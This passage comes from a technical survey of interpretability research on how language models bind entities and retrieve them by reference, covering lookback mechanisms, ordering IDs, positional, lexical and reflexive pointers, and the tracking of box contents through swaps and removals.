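Stories that mention the drinks in a different order from the people would help distinguish one long lookback from two short ones. If the coffee is mentioned before the beer but Bob still acts before Carla, the person's code no longer matches the drink's code, so the two explanations predict different answers.

### The visibility lookback

Some stories state whether each character can observe the other. In one example from Prakash and colleagues, Carla fills a cup with beer, Bob fills a bottle with coffee, and neither can observe the other's actions. The correct answer to what Carla believes the bottle contains is "unknown". If Carla could observe Bob, the answer would be "coffee".

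The proposed mechanism starts with a visibility ID, a code that the model forms at the sentence about who can observe whom. One copy stays in that sentence as an address, and another goes to later tokens, including those of the question, as a pointer. When the two match, attention brings information about the observed character to the later tokens, so the model can use Bob's part of the story to answer a question about Carla.

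The three patches from the previous section fit this account. Up to layer 23, the later tokens have not yet received their copy, so patching the visibility sentence also changes the pointer. After layer 31, the later tokens already hold the payload. Between these layers, patching only one place combines a new address with an old pointer, or the reverse, so the model fetches nothing and still answers "unknown".

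The evidence is weaker here than for the drinks, partly because a gradual movement of information could also explain the gap. The patches covered every token of a sentence at once, so it is unclear from them how compact the visibility ID is or which word holds it. The mechanism also fits the definition of a lookback less closely, because the reference arises in the same sentence that serves as its address. Only the pointer has to move to another part of the text, whereas in the binding lookback both copies do.

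The content of the payload is also unsettled. Prakash and colleagues tried to identify it by blocking attention from the second visibility sentence to the first visibility sentence, to the second sentence of the story, or to both, and then restoring that attention one layer at a time. Interchange intervention accuracy fell in each case.

Part of this drop occurs because the visibility sentence names both characters, and the model must first fetch their ordering IDs, which are in place by about layer 15. But accuracy stayed low beyond that layer, especially when both earlier sentences were blocked, so the model seems to fetch something more at the visibility sentence. Prakash and colleagues speculate that this is the ordering ID of the observed character.

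This is a reasonable guess, but blocking attention shows where information comes from, not what it is. The payload could equally be the observed drink or a summary of everything Bob did. In a story with two people, all three possibilities lead from Carla to the same answer, coffee. Adding a third person would distinguish some of them, since Carla might observe Bob but not David. However, the models were unreliable on such stories.

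### Other stories and other models

All CausalToM stories share nearly the same wording, so the model might handle them in a way it uses nowhere else. Prakash and colleagues therefore repeated what experiments they could on BigToM, which has more varied stories and answers that can be several words long.

One experiment tested whether the pointer depends on a character's position in the story. It paired a BigToM story with a question from a different story, about someone who does not appear in the first. The model answered "unknown". The experiment then replaced the vector at that person's name with the vector from a run on the person's own story. Between layers 9 and 28, this made the model give an answer from the first story. The person's name still did not appear in that story, so the vector must have carried something other than the name, and an ordering ID is a natural candidate.

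They also repeated the final-token test on pairs of unrelated stories. In one pair, the original answer was "almond milk", the counterfactual answer was "thrilling plot", and the original story also mentioned oat milk. Patching layers 33 to 51 produced "oat milk", and patching after layer 59 produced "thrilling plot". This test is harder than the one with coffee and tea because a pointer formed in a story about a plot had to work in a story about milk.

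| Llama-3-70B | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Final token holds the answer pointer | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Final token holds the answer | after 56 | after 59 |
| Patching the visibility sentence alone works | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| Patching the later tokens alone works | after 31 | after 26 |
| Patching both works | after 10 | all layers |

The answer lookback occurs at nearly the same layers in both datasets. The gap in which neither visibility patch works alone is about as wide in both, but comes several layers earlier in BigToM. Matching layers are only weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because two different mechanisms could run at the same depth. The subspaces for the answer pointer also differed between the datasets. Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM results preliminary. They could not build suitable counterfactuals for every experiment, and they ran the two-sided test of the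 source references, the most informative test of whether this is a lookback at all, only on the templated stories.

They report the same mechanism on CausalToM for the other two models, but only from whole-vector patches, because the subspace searches would have needed too much computing power. The results therefore support the same algorithm in models of 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters from two developers, but they don't show whether the smallest and largest models also keep their pointers in a small subspace.

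The last extension added a third person, container and drink. With only two drinks, a code for "first" or "second" is hard to tell from a cruder one, such as a mark on whichever drink came last, because swapping either code leads to the only other drink. With three, the patched model has to pick the right one of two alternatives. Prakash and colleagues ran this version on Qwen2.5-14B, without visibility sentences, and found the binding and answer lookbacks again. That makes a simple two-way switch unlikely in this model, though three items are few compared with the lists and longer texts to which the lookback claim is meant to apply.

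## What the pointer contains: position, name or the answer itself

In the belief stories, the pointer behaved like an ordering ID. But those stories have two or at most three characters, so almost every character comes first or last. A model could handle these stories by counting and still need another method to find the ninth item in a list of twenty. For longer lists, its pointer might contain a name or a reference to the answer itself, which would be easy to miss in an experiment with two characters.

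The idea that models match on order comes from two earlier studies, and their methods partly explain why other kinds of reference went unnoticed.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to track which country goes with which person. They proposed that it attaches the same abstract code, a binding ID, to both members of a pair, so that Alice and France share one code and Bob and Thailand share another. The model would then answer a question about Bob by finding the country with his code. In lookback terms, the code at "Thailand" is an address.

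Most of their experiments used LLaMA-30b, an early open model from Meta. In one, they replaced the vectors at "France" with those at the first country in an unrelated text and left all later tokens unchanged. Both countries should carry the code for the first pair, so the model should now link Alice to the new country, and it did.

That swap moves a country and its code together. To move only the code, Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to estimate the average difference between the vectors at the second country and those at the first. Individual countries cancel out, and the difference between the codes remains:

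$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[Z_{\text{second country}}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Z_{\text{first country}}\right].$$

Adding $\Delta$ at the first country and subtracting it at the second should swap the codes without changing the countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3, so the model nearly always preferred the other person's city. Swapping the two people's codes had the same effect. Making both swaps at once should restore the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Vectors that merely disrupted the model would instead do more damage in four places than in two. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

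However, averaging removes whatever is specific to Alice or France, so the experiment can only find a code that depends on a pair's place in the list. If the model also matched on names, the experiment would miss this unless name matching was strong enough to override the exchanged codes, and with two pairs it wasn't. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) also exchanges averaged codes in a similar way, on prompts with two pairs.

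Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the codes carry over between tasks. In capital-city texts with three pairs, they removed the codes, which lowered accuracy to about chance, and then added codes estimated from other tasks.

| Task that supplied the codes | Accuracy on capital cities |
|---|---|
| Capital cities | 0.88 |
| Capital cities, with all the people listed before all the countries | 0.87 |
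| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| None | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |
| Chance | 0.33 |

This is good evidence that simple pairing tasks share a code, at least in this model. The second row also shows that the code doesn't depend on the two items sharing a sentence pattern. The biography results are harder to interpret because each biography spans many tokens and the method estimates a code at only one place.

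One task did not fit the binding ID account. Feng and Steinhardt had Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, classify a film review by answering with the letter of an option listed earlier in the prompt, such as "C: Negative" or "A: Positive". They then copied in vectors from a run with the letters swapped. Copying only the vectors from the last part of each option word ("ative" in "Negative") to the end of its line switched the answer almost every time. The binding ID account predicts no change here, because "Negative" is the first option in both prompts and should have the same code in both. The copied vectors must therefore have contained information about the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt called this direct binding and treated it as an exception, but later work suggests that models store names in this way quite often.

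### Ordering IDs

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that a binding ID behaves much like a counter rather than an arbitrary label. Their texts listed seven objects and the boxes that held them, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and ended with a question about one box. They collected the vectors at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the vectors lined up along one direction in the order the boxes were mentioned.

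Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for Box Z, the first box, along this direction in equal steps. With successive steps, the model answered "stone", "map", "map" again, "string", "watch" and "meat". It skipped the coat in the fourth box, so the steps don't correspond perfectly to items, but its answers still followed the order of the list.

This order differs from a token's position in the text. When Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, every later token moved but the order of the boxes stayed the same. A box's place along the direction correlated strongly with its order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. Feng and Steinhardt had earlier found something similar: when they edited the position information that attention uses so that two people appeared to swap places, the model's answers stayed almost unchanged. In this literature,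 a "positional" code therefore usually means a place in a sequence of items.

The numbering doesn't depend on the items being related either. Dai and colleagues wrote texts that mention an apple and Box E without putting the apple in the box, and the codes of such unrelated items still corresponded closely. A model that matched items by order alone would therefore pair some that don't belong together.

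An earlier experiment by Feng and Steinhardt also hinted that order might fail in longer lists. They tested many artificial codes made by mixing real ones. The model could tell two pairs apart when their codes were far apart, but did no better than chance when they were close. If the code is a position on a line, twenty items have to share that line, and neighbours may become hard to distinguish.

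### Three candidates for the pointer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this on lists of up to 20 groups. They distinguish three mechanisms by what the pointer at the final token contains. For example, the list might be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and the question "What does Tim love?"

- In the positional mechanism, the pointer contains the place of Tim's group. It means "fourth", and the model fetches what the fourth person loves.
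- In the lexical mechanism, it contains the name "Tim", and the model fetches what stands in the group with that name.
- In the reflexive mechanism, it contains a reference to "tea" itself, which leads the model back to the word "tea".

The reflexive mechanism helps the model answer questions that run the other way, such as "Who loves tea?" To answer this lexically, the model would need the address "tea" at the word "Tim", but it reads "Tim" before "tea" and information cannot flow backwards. It can instead copy a reference to "Tim" forward to "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves that reference, passes it to the final token and uses it to find "Tim".

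On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with the counterfactual list "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea." The question is now "What does Ann love?", so the answer is pie. They copied the vector at the final token from the run on this list into the run on the original list.

| What the moved vector contains | Its value | Answer from the original list |
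|---|---|---|
| Position | second group | jam |
| Name | Ann | ale |
| Reference to the answer | pie | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | none | tea |

"Pie" is ambiguous because it is also the correct answer to the counterfactual question. The vector might contain the answer itself, in which case the model would have carried it forward and would not need to look anything up.

To settle this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used counterfactuals whose answer is missing from the original list. In their example, Ann loves cod. The patched model should output "cod" if the moved vector contains the answer, but not if it contains only a pointer, because cod isn't in the original list. They tested gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, with questions about the first item in a group, where the reflexive mechanism is strongest. When they patched the last layer before retrieval, the model did not output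 the missing answer.

This failure can't be explained by the model avoiding words that are not in the prompt, because the same patch did produce the missing word when applied one layer later, after retrieval had begun. Another version of the experiment left the answer in the original list but stopped the final token from attending to it. Again, patching before retrieval failed to produce the counterfactual answer, and patching one layer later succeeded. Together, these results are strong evidence for a pointer, at least in this model.

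### What happens in the middle of a list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians and their instruments. They also tested two of the models on eight other tasks, with subjects ranging from laboratory experiments to Python dictionaries.

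At the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer. In the middle, only about 20 per cent of gemma-2-2b-it's answers matched the one predicted by position. The same U-shaped pattern appeared across models and tasks, although position was more effective in larger Qwen models.

The 20 per cent figure understates the influence of order because it counts only exact matches. Many answers matched none of the three predictions, and most of these came from places in the list near the one the positional pointer indicated.

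The name and the reflexive pointer are more precise. How much the model relies on each depends on where the answer comes in its group. The model mainly uses the name when the answer comes last, as in "What does Tim love?", and the reflexive pointer when it comes first, as in "Who loves tea?". When the answer is the middle item in a group of three, the model uses both.

The references in these experiments point to different items, so the results show which reference the model follows when they conflict. They don't imply that the model gets the middle of an ordinary list wrong 80 per cent of the time. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with the name or the reflexive pointer, gemma-2-2b-it consistently chose the item that both indicated.

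Longer lists also make the text longer, and either could blur the order. To separate the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with neutral sentences until they were as long as a list of 20. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of items matters more than the length of the text, at least over this range. A simple classifier trained to predict a group's position from the model's vectors showed a similar pattern. It easily separated the first and last groups but confused those in the middle, more so as the number of groups grew. This fits the earlier finding that nearby codes are hard to tell apart.

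It also explains why experiments with two characters favour order so heavily. In a list of two, every item is at one end.

### A formula for the mixture

To find out how much each mechanism contributes, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score of each possible answer after a patch. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. The answer in group $i$ gets the score

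$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

The positional term is a bell curve centred on group $i_P$, so neighbouring groups also gain some score. Its width depends on the place in the list,

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma,$$

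where $n$ is the number of groups. The lexical term adds a bonus to group $i_L$ alone, because $\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\}$ is 1 for that group and 0 for every other. The reflexive term does the same for group $i_R$. Both bonuses can vary with the place in the list. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

In the example with Ann, $i_P = 2$, $i_L = 1$ and $i_R = 3$. "Jam" gets the highest value from the bell curve. "Ale" and "pie" each get a lower value plus a bonus, and "tea" gets only a small value from the tail. If the curve is narrow, "jam" has a good chance of winning. If it is wide, even a moderate bonus can make "ale" or "pie" win.

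Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 patches for each combination of the three places in a list of 20 and averaged the results for each combination, which gave 8,000 probability distributions. They fitted the formula to 70 per cent of these and split the rest between validation and testing. The fitted curve was narrow at the start of the list, widened in the middle and narrowed again towards the end.

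They measured the fit by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The table gives the scores for gemma-2-2b-it on the music task.

| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but with an exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
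| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without name | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. An exact position alone averages 0.44, which is worse than the 0.5 from treating every group as equally likely. It scores this low partly because it puts all the probability on one group and gets no credit for a near miss. Blurring the position raises the average to about 0.76 without the other two mechanisms. The names and reflexive pointers still matter, but much of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95 comes from using an exact position instead of a blurred one.

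Order also explains more of the results for qwen2.5-7b-it on the same task. An exact position and equal probabilities both scored about 0.55, a blurred position alone reached about 0.83, and the full formula scored 0.92 to 0.94. So both models use all three references, but in different proportions.

The similarity of 0.95 is between distributions averaged over many patches, and averaging hides variation between prompts. It doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95 per cent of individual answers. The formula also leaves out some interactions. For example, the name had less effect when the reflexive pointer indicated a nearby group. The formula summarises well how the references compete on these tasks, but it doesn't fully describe the computation behind them.

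### Longer and less tidy text

Lists in a fixed format are unlike most of what a model reads. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the wording of each group in two of the tasks, and the pattern stayed the same. They also inserted filler sentences between the groups, such as "this is a known fact", which contain nothing to keep track of. Gemma-2-2b-it did the box task with up to 500 tokens of filler between consecutive groups.

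The balance between the mechanisms barely changed when the filler made the text ten times longer. With more filler, the name had less effect and order had somewhat more, but order also became less precise. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, the model retained almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents ("lost in the middle"). If the name signal weakens and the order becomes less precise, the model would indeed have little information for finding the right item. But the evidence comes from one small model and from filler text that mentions no people or objects. A real document would add many more things to track, which seems to do more harm than length alone.

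### Two references in one attention head

The model could keep these references in separate heads, with one head matching order and another matching names. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) examined individual heads of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B while the models processed lists of nine objects in boxes.

They compared the final token's query $q$ with two kinds of key. One key, $k^+$, comes from the box whose order matches the question, and the other, $k^-$, comes from a box whose order does not. Averaged over many prompts, the difference

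$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,{k^+}^{\!\top}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,{k^-}^{\!\top}\right]$$

isolates the directions in which the query and key match on order. A similar comparison, with prompts that ask about a different object, isolates the directions for names. Order usually took up 2 or 3 directions and names 9 or 10.

Lee and colleagues then swapped parts of the keys between the correct box and another box. Swapping only the order directions moved some of the attention to the other box, as did swapping only the name directions. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random directions had a negligible effect. A single head can therefore match on order and names at the same time.

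This gives a simple reason why an additive formula fits so well. If a query and a key each contain an order part and a name part, their dot product is roughly the sum of two separate matches. However, part of the attention score came from neither set of directions, so these heads probably use other information as well.

### What is left of the general claim

These experiments support retrieval by reference. Before retrieval, the final token contains information that locates the answer in the text but fails when the answer isn't there. The experiments contradict both the claim that models use only one kind of reference and a definition of the lookback that requires ordering IDs.

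The three mechanisms also differ in how well they fit the definition of a lookback. The positional one fits best, because a group's number serves as both address and pointer. In the lexical one, the question already contains the name, so the model doesn't need to copy it from the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by stopping the name in the question from attending to any item in the list, and accuracy stayed at 90 per cent. The match therefore depends on the same word appearing twice, as in an induction head, except that the model has to move the name to the final token before using it.

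The reflexive mechanism needs two retrievals in a row, first of the pointer and then of the answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it, accuracy fell to 6 per cent, so the model does have to fetch the pointer from the list. But the pointer originates at the answer's own token, and the address it refers to is already there, so only the pointer has to be copied to other tokens.

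Even references based on order can involve more than a single number. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that give several facts about each person, such as where Jose was born and where he lives now. They found a code with two coordinates, one for the person and one for the relation, and changing either coordinate shifted the model towards the corresponding fact. Relations with similar meanings had similar codes, so the second coordinate does not depend only on order. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which one token carries separate information about the current entity and the previous one, though the models tested made only limited use of the information about the previous one.

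Comparing two tasks only on short lists tends to make them look more alike than they are, because order will usually show up in both. In a long list, a test that moves only the order code may make them look less alike than they are, because names can keep the answer unchanged even when the two tasks share that code. To avoid both errors, researchers need long lists and counterfactuals in which order, name and answer each point to a different item.

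## When the described state changes

The lists in the previous experiments describe facts that stay the same until the question, such as Tim being paired with tea. In stories, recipes and programs, the facts often change along the way. If a text puts a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S and then swaps them, a model that relies on the first description will get both boxes wrong.

The model can't correct what it stored at "sock", because information never flows from later tokens to earlier ones. But *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that a later token can still use an address held at an earlier one. So after the swap, the model can either write a new version of the facts or keep the old version and change what it looks up.

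### The circuit for unchanging boxes

Work on this question builds on an earlier study in which the boxes' contents do not change. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, a 2024 paper whose first author was also Prakash, used path patching to identify the attention heads involved when Llama-7B finds the object in one of seven boxes.

Ordinary patching replaces a head's output and lets the change spread through the rest of the model, so it doesn't reveal which later component made use of that output. Path patching tests one connection at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents it as a formal way to express claims about where in a model a behaviour arises, and *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the procedure:

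1. Run the model on an original prompt and on a corrupted one, and save what every head does.
2. Run the original prompt again with one head, the sender, replaced by its output from the corrupted run. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record what a chosen receiver would now compute.
3. Run the original prompt once more, change only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the effect on the answer.

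The other heads stay fixed in the second step, so the effect can't have passed through a third head. The receiver can be the model's final output, a later head's query (which affects where that head reads) or that head's value (which affects what it copies).

In Llama-7B, the search worked backwards from the answer and found four groups of heads. The first group collects information at the first mention of the queried box, and the second brings it to the box's label in the question. The third carries it to the final token, where it shapes the queries of the fourth group. The fourth group then attends to the object and copies it. The second and third groups mostly carry the object's position, which is effectively the pointer of a lookback.

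After pruning, the circuit had 72 heads. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, accuracy stayed at the full model's 0.66. The circuit also remained after further training. In a version of Llama-7B trained on conversations, the same 72 heads recovered 97 per cent of the full model's accuracy, and in two versions trained on arithmetic they recovered 89 and 88 per cent. Random sets of heads recovered almost nothing. In the two arithmetic models, the circuit had grown to about 175 heads, but the added heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

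### Two ways to handle a swap

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, added a change to the described state. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of Boxes S and R are then swapped, and the question is what is in Box R.

The first hypothesis, a global state update, is that when the model reads the swap, it encodes the whole new situation (the sock in R, the rabbit in S and the toy in T) and later reads the answer from that encoding. The second, retrieval conditioned rebinding, is that the model keeps the original pairs and applies the swap only when it looks for the answer.

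The second hypothesis relies on binding IDs. Suppose R and the rabbit share the code 0, S and the sock share 1, and T and the toy share 2. A swap of the boxes with codes $i$ and $j$ then exchanges these two codes when the model looks for an object, and leaves all others as they are:

$$\rho_{i,j}(i) = j, \qquad \rho_{i,j}(j) = i, \qquad \rho_{i,j}(k) = k \ \text{ for every other code } k.$$

Here $i = 0$ and $j = 1$. A question about Box R starts with code 0, which becomes 1, the code for the sock. A question about Box S starts with 1, which becomes 0, the code for the rabbit. Box T keeps its code of 2, which leads to the toy. In lookback terms, the swap changes the pointer but not the addresses or payloads.

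To distinguish the hypotheses, Oh and Demberg first traced information through Google's Gemma2-9B with interchange interventions on 300 examples. In the later layers, information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the final token. Information about the two boxes instead had its effect mainly from the swap sentence onwards.

They count this as evidence against a global update, in which information about the sock would have passed through an updated representation of Box R. The result does rule out a model that copies the word "sock" into a new entry for that box. But a model could update globally by writing a full table of references at the swap ("R has item 1, S has item 0, T has item 2") and still fetch "sock" from its first mention.

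In another experiment bearing on that possibility, Oh and Demberg patched the full stop after the swap sentence and then asked about each of the three boxes. If the full stop held a complete table, the patch should have shifted the answers for all three, but it affected only one. Patching the colon at the end of the prompt had a stronger effect for every box. Any hypothesis predicts the effect at the colon, since everything the model uses has to reach the final token. The narrow effect at the full stop is more informative, although a patch to one token would miss a table spread over several words of the swap sentence. The results were similar with five boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap.

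This kind of test gives quite different results for a model that does carry an updated state. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) describes a model that tracks a hidden ball as cups change places, passing a memory from one group of video frames to the next. Copying that memory from one game into another midway through switched 98 per cent of the later answers to those of the first game.

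### The heads that redirect retrieval

Oh and Demberg then used path patching to find the heads responsible. They worked backwards through five stages, kept a fixed number of heads at each stage, and pruned those that contributed less than 1 per cent. A search like this always returns some heads, so the important test is how well they perform on new prompts.

In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads remained. With the others ablated, the model chose the correct object in 89 per cent of 300 new examples, compared with 100 per cent for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads reached 34 per cent, about what guessing among three objects would give. However, the correct object's average logit lead over the alternatives fell from 8.87 in the full model to 2.76 in the smaller circuit, so the omitted heads contribute more than the accuracy suggests.

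The heads form a chain. One head passes on information about the swap, nine update the position to look for, 17 bring the resulting reference to the final token (Group B), and 11 use it to find the object (Group A). The fifth stage was supposed to supply heads that mark the boxes, but none remained after pruning. Oh and Demberg suggest that the information may already be in the residual stream by then.

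They tested whether these heads select an address by patching only their attention patterns, the weights that determine where they read. In the counterfactual prompt, Box S comes first and contains an egg, and Box R comes second and contains a tree. After the swap, the egg is in Box R, so the answer to a question about Box R is the first item. The first item in the original prompt is the rabbit. If the transplanted patterns redirect retrieval, the score of "rabbit" should rise, even though it is not the answer to either prompt.

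Patching Group B raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. In a control, the counterfactual had different objects but the same boxes and swap, and the logit of its object, "egg", rose by only 0.26.

The result for "rabbit" is good evidence that Group B helps determine where the model reads. The control adds little, because attention weights contain no words and were unlikely to introduce "egg" when the prompt didn't mention one. The score of "toy" would have been a stricter control, since the toy is in the original prompt but at neither of the two positions. The 6.79 is a change in score, not a count of changed answers. The correct object leads by 8.87 on average, so a change of 6.79 would often not be enough to make the model say "rabbit" unless the score of "sock" also fell.

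Group B had a similar role in Gemma3-12B and Llama3.1-8B, but not clearly in Llama3.2-3B. Patching Group A raised the score of "egg" in all three. Oh and Demberg interpret this as retrieval of the object, but it is hard to see how attention weights alone could raise that score.

### Queries and keys in Gemma and Llama

A lookback also requires a pointer in the query that matches addresses in the keys. To test for this match, Oh and Demberg first estimated the code for each binding ID in Group B. They did this by averaging queries and keys over 100 prompts with random words, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done for whole vectors. They then changed the code in the query, the keys, or both. Changing only one should redirect attention to the other item, while changing both should restore the match and cancel the effect.

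The table gives the shift in attention towards the other item, as the change in the logarithm of the ratio between the two.

| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma2-9B behaves as expected if it uses a lookback. Changing the query multiplied the ratio by about 14 on average, and changing both the query and the keys cancelled the shift. The keys at the object words mattered most for the answer. Changing only the keys at the box labels redirected attention but barely changed the answer's score, which is consistent with the address being stored beside the payload.

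In the Llama models, changing the keys had a clear effect, but changing the query had no more effect than a random change, and the effects did not cancel when both were changed. Oh and Demberg conclude that both families use the same strategy, but that the binding signature appears in both queries and keys in Gemma and mainly in keys in Llama. They tested two models per family, and the pattern was very faint in Gemma3-12B, so the contrast rests largely on Gemma2-9B. It might reflect differences between individual models as much as between families.

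The Llama result is also a problem for the lookback claim. An attention score depends on the query as well as the key, so something in the query must respond to the changed keys. It may be a pointer that the averages missed, since Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their method would underestimate a code that is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces. Until someone finds this pointer, the Llama experiments are stronger evidence for remapping at question time than for a match between two copies of one reference.

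Even for Gemma2-9B, the requirement that pointer and address come from the same source remains open. The two-sided test showed this for the belief stories, but Oh and Demberg do not report an equivalent test.

### More than one swap

With a single swap, the model has to remap one reference once. Several swaps are harder because their order matters. Suppose the text swaps R and S, then S and T. Box S now contains the toy. To find it by remapping, the model has to apply the latest swap first, going from S to T, and then the earlier one, which doesn't affect T. In the opposite order, it would go from S to R and wrongly answer "rabbit". Each step depends on the result of the one before, so the model can't simply collect all the swaps at once.

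Other changes don't have this difficulty. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on problems about people standing in a line. When the people moved by a given number of units, models tended to gather one person's moves and add them up out of sequence, which works because the order of additions doesn't matter. When people swapped places, the weaker models failed to update the line coherently.

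*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state changes into four classes by the kind of program assignment they involve, and puts swaps in the hardest class. Under a standard conjecture about computational complexity, no single transformer of the kind usually studied can solve every problem in that class at every length. In the paper's tests, leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on simple assignments but scored near zero on the hardest problems.

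A transformer can still learn to follow long sequences of swaps, up to some limit. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models on a million sequences, each with 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to output the arrangement after every step.

The researchers compared the models' internal computations with what several algorithms would produce. The results matched an associative algorithm, which combines steps in groups, rather than one that applies a single step per layer. Each token represents the combined effect of two steps after the first layer, and this number doubles with each further layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. Some models used a variant that first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which eliminates half the possible arrangements, and then combines steps in groups to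 choose among the rest. These models generally handled longer sequences less well than the others.

This is evidence for a different algorithm. The intermediate tokens hold combined changes, and the idealised version of the algorithm reads from a token a fixed distance back, without matching a reference. It also differs somewhat from the global update of the first hypothesis, because a token holds the effect of the last few steps before it holds the full arrangement.

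The training may explain the difference from the box experiments. Li and colleagues trained the model to give the complete arrangement at every step, which ordinary text rarely includes. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) found that transformers needed this kind of dense supervision to learn to follow shuffled variables in records of Python sessions. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same algorithms for situations described in natural language.

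### Adding and removing objects

Evidence from natural language counts against both step-by-step tracking and a complete updated state. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts that describe seven boxes and then put objects in, take them out or move them. They trained linear classifiers to read the state of the boxes from CodeLlama-13B's activations at the final token. For objects the text had mentioned, classifiers that predicted an object's location scored below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12), while classifiers that predicted whether it was in the queried box scored close to 0.9 (chance was about 0.5).

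The earlier contents of the queried box did not show up in earlier layers either, so the model doesn't seem to replay the changes one after another. Tang and colleagues conclude that it gathers information in parallel once the question makes clear what is relevant. A linear classifier can miss information stored in another form, but the result fits the narrow effect of patching the full stop after a swap.

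How the information gets there depends on the operation. The model handles putting an object into a box much as it handles the original description. Path patching revealed the same four groups of heads, and the third again passed positional information to the last. A subspace trained to redirect the model among the originally listed objects worked just as well for the added ones. Many of the same individual heads were involved in the last two steps of the chain, but hardly any in the first two. This supports a lookback that uses a shared code but partly different heads.

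When an object is removed from a box, the model instead marks the object with a tag that makes it a less likely answer for any box. When Tang and colleagues erased this tag at the object's name in the removal sentence, the model started giving that object as an answer again. Erasing it at the box's label had no effect.

Tang and colleagues tested for the mistakes that a tag should cause if it does not depend on the box. If a hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, nothing should change. But CodeLlama-13B omitted the hat from Box 3 in 84 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49 per cent. When the text described removing a peach from one box and then putting it into another, CodeLlama-13B omitted the peach in 62 per cent of cases, but Llama-3.1-70B in only 1 per cent.

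These failures are strong evidence for the tag, at least in the smaller model, because the mechanism predicted errors that the usual tests don't reveal. They are also evidence against a lookback as the explanation of removal, because a pointer to Box 3 should still find the hat that nobody took out. So a single text about boxes can involve two mechanisms, one that retrieves objects by reference and another that suppresses them regardless of the reference.

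### Variables in a program

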